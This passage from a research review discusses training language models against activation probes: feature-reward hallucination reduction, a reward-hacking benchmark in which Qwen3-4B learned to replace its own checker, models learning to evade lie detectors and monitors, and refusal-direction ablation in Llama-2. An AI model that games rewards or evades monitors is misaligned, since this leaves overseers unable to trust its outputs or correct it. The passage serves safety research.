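Latent adversarial training, ReFAT and preventative steering with persona vectors all change a model's activations during training, but the training signal depends only on what the model writes. Developers can also base the signal on the activations, by running a probe on them and rewarding the model when the reading is good. A probe for false claims could replace a much more expensive fact-checker. But training can raise this reward either by making the model more truthful or by making the probe less accurate, and the reward is the same in both cases. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on 20 features was a training signal of this sort, and in long runs misalignment came back outside those features.

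### What the gradient passes through

How hard training pushes against the probe depends on how the reading enters the calculation. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and let $r(x,y)$ be a reward computed from a probe. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

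Suppose for now that the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so that each text has a fixed reward. Only $\pi_\theta$ then depends on the parameters. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy-gradient formula. The algorithm samples some answers, computes the parameter change that would make each one more likely, and weights that change by the reward, which is the probe's only contribution.

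Suppose a model gives a true answer half the time and an invented one half the time, and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.2. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the true answer, $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for the true answer and −0.5 for the invented one. The average of the score times $\nabla\log\pi$ is $0.5\times0.9\times0.5 - 0.5\times0.2\times0.5 = 0.175$. This is positive, so the true answer becomes more likely, even though the calculation doesn't include the direction that the probe reads.

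It does appear if developers put the probe's reading into the loss and differentiate through it. For a linear probe with reading $s = w\cdot h_\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta s = \Big(\frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} w$$

Every update now pushes the activation $h_\theta$ along $w$, regardless of what the model writes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a push of length 1 against $w$ would lower the reading from 2.6 to 1.6 but might not change the text.

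In an intermediate case, the probe reads the model being trained. The reward then also depends on $\theta$, so the full gradient gains a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)]$, which acts directly on the activations. Standard reinforcement learning omits this term because it treats the reward as constant in $\theta$. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, the term is zero.

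Using the probe only as a reward is therefore milder, but it is not safe by itself. Steven Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) points out that if a model produces a deceptive answer that the probe misses, the reward will make that answer more common. This can happen even when such answers are rare. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about five times in 50,000 samples, and each high reward makes it more likely to recur. A probe fitted before training can also lose accuracy as the model's parameters change, even if training does not directly push them to evade it. In general, optimising against a monitor can stop it from detecting a behaviour without removing the behaviour.

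### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims, using probes on the model's activations as the reward. The paper calls this method reinforcement learning from feature rewards. Checking a long factual answer takes a lot of work, since one from this model contains about 63 claims that a judge has to look up. The method assumes that the activations already carry some information about which claims are doubtful.

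To build the probes, Prasad and colleagues collected the model's answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history, from a set of about 20,000. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the checkable claims and used web search to label each one as supported or not. The probes learned to reproduce these labels from the activations of the original Gemma. Training and use then follow four steps:

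1. A localisation probe reads each token and predicts whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it. This divides the answer into claims.
2. A classification probe reads the activations across a whole claim and estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that probability is high, the model sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response to match. If the claim was that a treaty dates from 1846, it could stand by the date, say that it is unsure, or give a different one.
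4. A further probe scores the response. Retractions and corrections have separate probes, because a retraction only has to withdraw the right claim, while a correction also has to supply a true replacement.

During training, the probes in the fourth step read the activations of the frozen original model as it processes the learning model's response. The learning model can therefore raise its score only by writing something different, as in the policy-gradient formula above.

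The reward is the probe's score multiplied by a score for legibility and a score for staying on topic. The original model assigns the last two by reading the text. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a response that gets 0.9 from the probe but only 0.1 for legibility earns at most 0.09. This makes it harder to earn reward with strange text that happens to score well on the probe. Retracting is easier than correcting, so another constraint keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

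The probes made the training affordable. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with them for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

With the whole system running, hallucinations (false claims that the model presents as fact) fell by 58%. The table breaks down this reduction per 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced.

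| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations avoided or resolved |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions themselves resolve false claims | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

The trained model alone accounts for only the first 10 points of the reduction. The other 48 require running the probes alongside it to flag claims as it writes. The largest part comes from the model's own context, because once an answer contains a correction, the model writes the rest more carefully. This effect doesn't require training. With the same monitoring and its own corrections placed in the text, the original Gemma achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model reached without corrections in the text. The full figure also depends on generating 32 responses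 to each flagged claim and using the reward probes to pick the best.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from the model saying less or made its answers worse in other ways. A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims, but the trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2.

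Probes on the model's activations also ranked the model's responses better than the model's own written grades did, which is the main reason to prefer a probe over asking the model. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then picked the best either with the probes or by asking the model to grade them from 1 to 10. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often.

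### Whether the probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues expected the monitoring probes to keep working, since training never rewarded or penalised their readings. On the trained model's activations, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. It is hard to say whether training made the probes less accurate. Before training, the classification probe scored 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that test used claims that Gemini had already marked out, not the localisation probe's rougher divisions of the text.

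The reward probes faced more pressure because training selected for high scores on them, and the comparison for them is cleaner. Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose among 32 responses twice, once reading the original model's activations and once reading the trained model's. The chosen responses fixed or properly retracted essentially the same share of claims both times. The probes therefore still ranked responses about as well after 360 steps of training, though the comparison comes from a single run.

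Gemini with web search was again the final judge in all these tests, and it had also produced the labels that trained the probes. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes have probably learned to accept it too, and the evaluation would not reveal the error. Prasad and colleagues reduced this worry by auditing many of the labels by hand. They also say that more optimisation might change the result.

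Reading a frozen copy protects the score, because the network that the probes read never changes. The less obvious drawback is that this network is processing text that another model wrote. If the trained model comes to represent a claim as false while still asserting it, the frozen copy's activations will not reveal this. During training, then, the probes evaluate only the text, using little compute and drawing on the frozen copy's knowledge, and the trained model's internals are examined only in the tests after training.

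### A benchmark for reward hacking

This method suits false claims because a model can nearly always truthfully say that it is unsure instead. On a hard programming problem, the honest alternative is often to fail. Wong (2025) tested probes in such a setting in *Steering RL Training*. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was rewarded for solving programming problems, but it could supply its own version of the function that checked its solution. Exploiting a loophole like this is called reward hacking. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in only 0.09% of cases. When trained without any intervention, it discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models exploited it in 79% of their answers.

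Wong compared two uses of a monitor. A penalty lowers the reward of any answer the monitor flags, while screening drops flagged answers from the update. The monitors were the true labels, the true labels with 10% or 30% flipped at random, a judge model that read the code, and a probe trained on the original model's activations. The probe affected only the reward, and no gradient passed through it. Wong ran each setup three times.

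With the probe as a penalty, no run learned to reward hack and the hacking rate was 0%, although the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. A penalty based on true labels with 90% accuracy did worse. One run learned to hack, and the hacking rate averaged 15%. Wong suggests that the probe may pick up early signs of hacking that the labels miss.

The kind of error may matter as well. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed hacks equally, but only a missed hack lets the model be rewarded for hacking. The judge model was right only about half the time, but it caught 85–95% of hacks, and using it as a penalty also gave some protection. False alarms instead harm the model's programming ability, which was worse after training with less accurate monitors.

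The size of the penalty can determine whether training reinforces hacking. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a hack earns 1, minus a penalty if the monitor flags it. If the monitor catches nine hacks in ten and the penalty is 1, a hack still earns 0.1 on average. On problems where most honest attempts fail, that is better than the usual result of 0, so training reinforces hacking. A penalty of 2 lowers the average to −0.8. Wong found this failure in a run with the 90% monitor and a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution.

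Screening was less reliable. One of the three runs that screened with the probe learned to hack, as did two of the three that screened with the judge. Dropping an answer doesn't discourage the model from producing similar ones, and when a monitor flags more than half the answers, the few hacks it misses make up a large share of what remains. Even with perfect labels, hacking rose to 0.9% under screening, apparently because the model kept trying to replace the checking function in answers that were otherwise correct.

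Wong also checked whether training had made the monitors less accurate. In runs where the model learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish, while in the others it changed little or improved. Wong thought the model seemed to be evading the monitors in some runs but had too few of them to be sure. Michael Clark, who also used the code, reports on the funding site Manifund that it replicates. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 paper on the same model, adds a medical chat in which the model can earn reward by flattering the user and a task of writing biographies. It describes general understanding of how to use monitors in training as still limited.

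### Lie detectors in preference learning

Developers can make the probe's influence on training one step less direct by using it only to decide who labels the training data. In preference learning, a labeller picks the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict these choices from the text, and the main model trains on the reward model's scores. A careless labeller may prefer a convincing lie. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) therefore proposed running a lie detector on each answer and sending the ones it flags to a more expensive labeller who can recognise the truth.

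Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the scheme on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model. They simulated both labellers by giving a truthful answer a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the labels favour the lie is

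$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{lie}}}{e^{R_{lie}}+e^{R_{truth}}}$$

which comes to about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one.

The detector has to catch nearly every lie, because the reward model can learn which kinds of lie the labels favour. If the detector catches 60% of lies, the labels favour a lie in only $0.4\times73\% + 0.6\times12\% \approx 36\%$ of comparisons, so they favour honesty on average. But they still favour any kind of lie that the detector regularly misses 73% of the time, and reinforcement learning can shift the main model towards it.

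With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 14% for the largest, though the result for the largest rests on few runs. The downward trend was robust for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and noisier for the Qwen models. The probe worked better on larger models, which were also more honest before reinforcement learning began. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the starting model's honesty usually mattered about as much as how strongly the reward model favored undetected lies.

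The probe also kept working after this training. Hollinsworth and colleagues normally measured deception by running the probe on the original model's activations. When they retrained the probe on the trained model's activations, the rate of undetected deception changed no more than it did between repeated runs.

The detector was much more sensitive to its training data. A detector that was trained on the same kind of conversation as the task and caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of Llama's honest answers and 1.9% of Qwen's. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest answers from Llama and 43% to 67% from Qwen. A detector trained on answers written by other models could also flag more than half of the honest answers written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama. False alarms on that scale remove the savings, because every flagged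 answer goes to the expensive labeller.

A cheaper version of the scheme omits that labeller and rejects every answer the detector flags. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, this version left about as much undetected deception as the one with the labeller. That is encouraging, because the amount stayed about the same even though no labeller checks the flagged answers, which creates a stronger training incentive to exploit the detector's errors.

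The test conditions were favourable in some respects. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and the conversation always contained enough information to recognise the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that reads only the text could therefore have done well. They did not test lies about things that only the model knows, where a probe would be most valuable.

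### When honesty is the easier solution

Prasad and colleagues explain their result by saying that the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than a way around the probe. The other experiments fit this explanation and suggest what makes honesty easier to learn.

One factor is whether the model can be rewarded for honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and Jenner (2025) that optimised models to keep a target behaviour while lowering a monitor's score, and the models learned to evade the monitor. No honest answer could have satisfied that objective, whereas a plain retraction could earn a good reward in the hallucination experiment.

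The result also depends on how far the model can drift from its starting point during training. Cundy and Gleave found that models became honest more reliably with a more accurate detector, less exploration, and a stronger limit on drift from an honest starting model. When their models sampled new answers throughout training and learned to evade the detector, they deceived more than 85% of the time. Training on a fixed set of answers kept the rate below 25%. Developers usually measure drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues held it near 0.15, which they say may be lower than in very aggressive training. They also cite Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that penalizing a model with a probe during reinforcement learning could teach it to evade the probe, but that a strong enough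 limit on drift or a heavy enough penalty prevented this.

These limits are a drawback when the intended behaviour is far from the starting model's. Keeping a model close to the original works if the original is honest, but a developer who wants to remove deception that the original already shows would be keeping the new model close to that deceptive behaviour.

### The dispute over training on internals

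Some writers think developers should never train a model on readings of its internals. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this "the Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model arrived at it or on the technique used to inspect that process. He argues that developers need the inspection technique to find out when a model is misbehaving, and that training on it would take away this warning when they most need it. Byrnes's essay quotes this argument alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

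Byrnes accepts that the argument applies to language models trained in the straightforward way, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect all bad reasoning, which he thinks is unlikely. He defends a narrower design modelled on the human brain. People can feel rewarded just by believing that a friend is happy, so the brain's reward seems to depend on a reading of its own internal state. He argues that this doesn't corrupt the reading, because rewards change what a person wants while a separate process keeps beliefs accurate. A language model lacks this separation, since the same parameters hold whatever wants and beliefs it has. Reading from a frozen copy of the model provides part of this separation, because rewards never change the network being read.

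Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work, argues for using interpretability in training. It says interpretability can show developers what a piece of training data would teach a model, so that they can change the lesson before the model learns it. Goodfire argues that developers who use the tools only for inspection will find problems only after training has produced them.

A 2026 reply to Mowshowitz on the forum LessWrong takes a middle position. It argues that all alignment training optimises some imperfect measure, whether of a model's answers or of its activations, and that there is no reason to rule out activations in advance. On this view, developers may train on a probe as long as they keep another measure out of training, one that does not fail in the same way as the probe.

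A small calculation shows why they need the second measure. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are false before training, and a probe catches 90% of them with no false alarms, so it flags 18. After training it flags 1. That could mean that only about 1 answer in 100 is now false and the probe works as before, or that 20 are still false and the probe catches only 5% of them. If someone checks 200 of the unflagged answers by other means, they should find about 38 false ones in the second case and probably none in the first.

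Both sides therefore agree that a reading loses some of its value as evidence once a model has trained on it. They disagree about whether any independent evidence remains. Mowshowitz's rule is easy to follow and verify, whereas independence is a matter of degree. A second probe, fitted to the same labels at a neighbouring layer, may share most of the first one's mistakes. Web searches and human audits are more independent, but they work only for claims that someone can check, and the case for reading a model's internals is strongest for claims that nobody can check.

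The feedback loop makes it harder to keep checks independent of training, because it trains on what each examination finds. If researchers refit a probe after every round and reward the model for the new reading, training puts pressure on whatever makes the concept readable, rather than on one fixed probe, and each fresh probe is a weaker check than the last. The tests by Prasad and colleagues and by Hollinsworth and colleagues each covered a single course of training against fixed probes, so they do not show whether the readings would survive several rounds.

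## What adversarial training changes inside a model

After researchers train a model against a weakness, the next step in the loop is to examine the model again, because training may have removed the mechanism they found, moved it, or left it in place and suppressed its effects. Much of the evidence on what changes comes from image classifiers, where researchers noticed years ago that robust networks seemed easier to interpret. More recent experiments compared how Llama-2-7B represents refusal with and without latent adversarial training (LAT).

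### Pictures from robust image classifiers

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained ordinary and robust classifiers on handwritten digits, small colour photographs, and part of the ImageNet photograph collection. For each test image, they computed how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, and displayed the result as a picture. These gradient pictures looked like noise for ordinary classifiers, but for robust ones they followed edges and other features that people can see. The team only clipped and rescaled the values for display, whereas earlier work had needed elaborate processing to get recognisable pictures from ordinary networks.

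They also let the adversary change images much more than it could during training. With a robust classifier, the altered image often looked like a member of another class, whereas with an ordinary classifier it looked like a noisy version of the original.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the activations in the layer just before a classifier's output. They took a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, and searched for a change to the source that would give it the target's activations:

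$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $R$ is the function that turns an image into these activations. If the source shows a dog and the target a fish, an ordinary network typically allows a solution that still looks like the dog, even though its activations almost match those of the fish. With a robust network, the solution looks like the fish. The robust network's solutions resembled their targets even when the search started from random noise or the target belonged to a class missing from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues forced the solution to stay close to the source, they could match the target's activations in the robust network only after allowing changes much larger than those used in training.

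They also searched for images that strongly activate one unit in this layer. In a robust network, the search produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, and found the same pattern from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most also contained the pattern, so it was not just a product of the search.

### Predictive but fragile features

A model by Tsipras and colleagues suggests why learning to ignore tiny perturbations has these effects. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that barely correlate with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean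 is three standard deviations from zero, and it predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time.

Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, so a classifier that relies on the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean examples in this setting has at most 19% accuracy against such an adversary. Adversarial training makes the model rely on the strong feature instead, which lowers its accuracy on clean examples somewhat.

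Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such fragile but predictive features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a tiny perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

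The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Since the visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, the perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify real photographs. In a harder version of the experiment, all images of the same class got the same false label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible content would then give wrong answers on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

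Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to preserve mainly what a robust network's final activations captured. Training on the rebuilt images, without adversarial examples, produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and perturbed images.

Several research groups replicated and extended these findings in replies published by the online journal *Distill*, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). One researcher narrowed the claim by constructing adversarial examples that do not use predictive features, so fragile features cannot explain every attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful fragile features are and proposed judging a feature by whether it helps under several kinds of training, not just classification.

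This account implies that ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because of what they learn. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people cannot perceive, no explanation can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. A tool that produces natural-looking pictures of such a network may be hiding the patterns it uses. Adversarial training would then make explanations clearer by changing the network's features, which a better tool could not do.

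### Readable gradients do not explain a mechanism

A gradient picture can look convincing without revealing how a classifier makes its decision. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 13 and 11. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to every score therefore leaves all predictions unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each score, and the right choice of function can make that gradient look like almost anything.

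This argument does not apply directly to the pictures by Tsipras and colleagues, because they show gradients of the loss, and adding the same amount to every score changes neither the loss nor its gradient. But Srinivas and Fleuret also illustrate that two models' loss gradients can differ greatly even when their losses do not.

Readable gradients do not require adversarial training either. Srinivas and Bordt attribute them to a network being less sensitive to changes that make an image look unnatural than to changes that keep it natural (*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, 2023). They found this in adversarially trained networks and also in networks trained with a penalty on large gradients or made robust by averaging over random noise. A readable gradient may therefore show mainly which changes a network ignores.

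Even a faithful gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes to one image. If it highlights a dog's ear, researchers still don't know which units detect the ear, how later layers use that information, or whether other units would take over if they disabled the ones responsible. To find out, they would need to intervene on the network's components, but these experiments altered only images and training data. The experiments show that adversarial training changes what a network responds to, but they don't identify a mechanism that the next round of training could target.

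### How overlapping features could help an attacker

Superposition offers an explanation in terms of a network's internal structure. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the first feature has a dimension to itself, the first row of $W^\top W$ is $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and only that feature affects its reconstruction. If features overlap, the row looks more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \ldots)$, and every feature with a nonzero entry interferes slightly.

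An attacker can make these small effects add up. If each input may change by at most 0.01, a feature with its own dimension shifts by at most 0.01. For a feature that overlaps by 0.1 with each of 99 others, changing all 100 inputs in the most damaging directions causes a shift of $0.01 + 99\times0.001 = 0.109$, almost 11 times as much. Ordinary inputs seldom cause this problem because few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel. The network can also learn a negative bias $b$ that suppresses the small interference that remains.

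Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations as large as 80% of the input's length. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the relationship between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks in both directions. They trained 30 small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, but vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Vulnerability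 therefore depends on how features are arranged as well as how much they overlap.

Changing how often features are active also changes the data, which complicates the comparison. The reverse experiment avoids this problem by comparing ordinary and adversarial training while keeping feature frequency the same. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Many robust networks also resisted attacks better than expected from their remaining superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of features affects robustness.

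Real networks are harder to test because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for feature overlap, assuming that more overlap raises the error when the number of active features is fixed. They examined versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against perturbations of different sizes. The more robust versions consistently had lower reconstruction error. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a multi-step attack but barely changed under a single-step attack.

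These results fit the superposition account but do not establish it for real networks. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet-18 directly, and adversarial training might make activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason. They say they cannot think of another reason, but acknowledge that adversarial examples may have several causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also develops the account using toy models and public datasets.

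### Counting features before and after training

Bereska's 2024 proposal called for measuring superposition in different networks and checking whether it predicts vulnerability. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a measure for this purpose. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

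$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has a share of 70% and the others 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, because the layer relies mostly on one feature. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In a layer with two neurons, the two examples score 2 and 1.3. A score above 1 means that features have to share dimensions. On toy networks, where the researchers could also measure superposition directly from the weights, the two measures correlated at 0.94.

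If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce the number of effective features, $F$. Bereska and colleagues found that it did so only under some conditions. On tasks with two classes, $F$ rose to as much as twice its original level. On tasks with ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60%. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

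Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, but a network without spare capacity has to drop features. Layers in the same network can also change in opposite directions. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers had up to four times as many as before. When the researchers cut the network's width to a quarter, the deep layers no longer gained features.

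The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may be smaller than it looks. Their ResNet-18 had to distinguish ImageNet's many classes, a much harder task than CIFAR-10's ten, so Bereska and colleagues' explanation would imply a loss of features. The measures also differ, since reconstruction error reflects how well a few features can describe an activation, while $F$ reflects how evenly a layer spreads its activation over features. $F$ can therefore rise even if the most harmful overlaps shrink. Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement is real.

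The feature counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they should only be compared under identical settings. Some patterns remain unexplained, such as three-class tasks on which moderate adversarial training increased the count and stronger training reduced it. Bereska and colleagues also did not test whether networks with fewer effective features were easier to interpret. But their results do show that adversarial training doesn't always make a model simpler inside, so the loop can't depend on that. If the model's deep layers gain features, a dictionary that was large enough before training may be too small afterwards.

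### A challenge to the evidence for superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a colleague of Gorton and Lewis at Goodfire, disputed much of the original evidence for superposition. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he argues that single neurons in early networks seemed to mix unrelated concepts because of ordinary, mostly fixable problems. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour that both share, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

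In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that partly explaining a neuron does not guarantee a full understanding of what it does. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and plans a technical paper.

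If he is right, real networks may contain less interference for attackers to exploit than the toy models suggest. The toy results would still hold, because the overlap in those models is visible in the weights. A network would also not be robust just because each of its neurons had one clear meaning. If later layers use the V-shape neuron to recognise cats, faint V-shaped contours in a picture of something else might still make those layers detect a cat.

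### Refusal after latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* compares three versions of the language model Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with adversarial training on the token embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. Lead author Alexandra Abbas and her colleagues expected LAT to make refusal harder to remove by spreading it over more directions, but they found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions and made it easier to remove.

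They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions, or components, that explain most of the variation in these differences. In the original model, the largest component explained 49% of the variation and the second explained 5%. The figures were 44% and 5% after embedding-level training, and 54% and 20% after LAT. Together, the top two components explained about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original.

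Abbas and colleagues also computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 and removed it from every layer while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests the models still refused, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% (16.9–23.9) | 20.4% (16.9–23.9) | 10.8% (8.1–13.4) |
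| Embedding-level training | 38.1% (33.9–42.3) | 24.0% (20.4–27.7) | 13.7% (10.7–16.6) |
| LAT | 16.9% (13.7–20.1) | 25.8% (22.0–29.5) | 16.9% (13.7–20.1) |

When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own direction, the LAT model refused least often. Its interval overlaps the original model's, so LAT may not have made the model any worse on this test, but it clearly refused less often than the model with embedding-level training. When they removed the original model's direction instead, the LAT model refused most often. The intervals overlap here too, and they call the improvement "not definitive".

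When each model is tested by removing its own refusal direction, its score depends on both how well it withstands the removal and how effective that direction is as an attack. Of the directions tested, the LAT model's did the most damage to all three models. When that direction was removed from each model, the LAT model still refused slightly more often than the other two. Its low score in the first column may therefore come from a more accurate estimate of the refusal direction rather than from weaker refusals.

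The opposite is true of embedding-level training. The model trained this way refused 38.1% of requests after its own refusal direction was removed, but only 13.7% after the LAT model's direction was removed. Its high score therefore comes largely from a poor estimate of the direction, and an attacker with a better estimate could remove much of the apparent protection.

The LAT model's direction also reduced the original model's refusals to 10.8%, compared with 20.4% for the original model's own direction, and the intervals do not overlap. Adversarial training thus gave researchers a more effective way to manipulate a mechanism the model already had. This is some of the most direct evidence that adversarial training can help interpretability, though it comes from one model, one way of removing refusal and one method of computing the direction.

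### Choosing the next target

The results suggest two targets for another round of training on the LAT model. One is its newly computed refusal direction, since removing it stops most refusals. The other is the plane spanned by the two large components, since removing both during training would keep the model from shifting its refusals to the rest of the plane. Coalson and Hong address the same problem by removing every direction found so far.

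Before training on the plane, researchers would need to find out what the second component does. It explains 20% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it might reflect their topic or wording and have no effect on refusal. Researchers could test this by adding and removing the component, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. If it had no effect on refusal, training the model to work without it would waste capacity and might make the model worse at telling requests apart.

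The loop depends on researchers checking an interpretation again after training. In the LAT experiment, relying on the old refusal direction would have been misleading. With that direction removed, the LAT model refused 134 of the 520 requests, compared with 106 for the original model, an apparent improvement. But with its own refusal direction removed, the LAT model refused only 88.

Comparing the old and new directions gives an early warning that tests using the old one may mislead. If their cosine similarity is $c$, removing the old direction leaves a fraction $1-c^2$ of a signal that lies along the new one. At a similarity of 0.7, about half the signal remains, so a test with the old direction would make the model look more robust than it is. A high similarity is reassuring but doesn't prove that the test is still valid, because the model may have learned to use the same direction differently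 or to refuse without it.

Researchers therefore have to repeat the causal tests as well as the measurement, and compare the results with those from before training. They also have to check how well a sparse autoencoder trained on the old model reconstructs the new model's activations. If it does so poorly, they need to retrain it before they use its features to choose the next target.

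## Testing interpretability tools with adversarial examples

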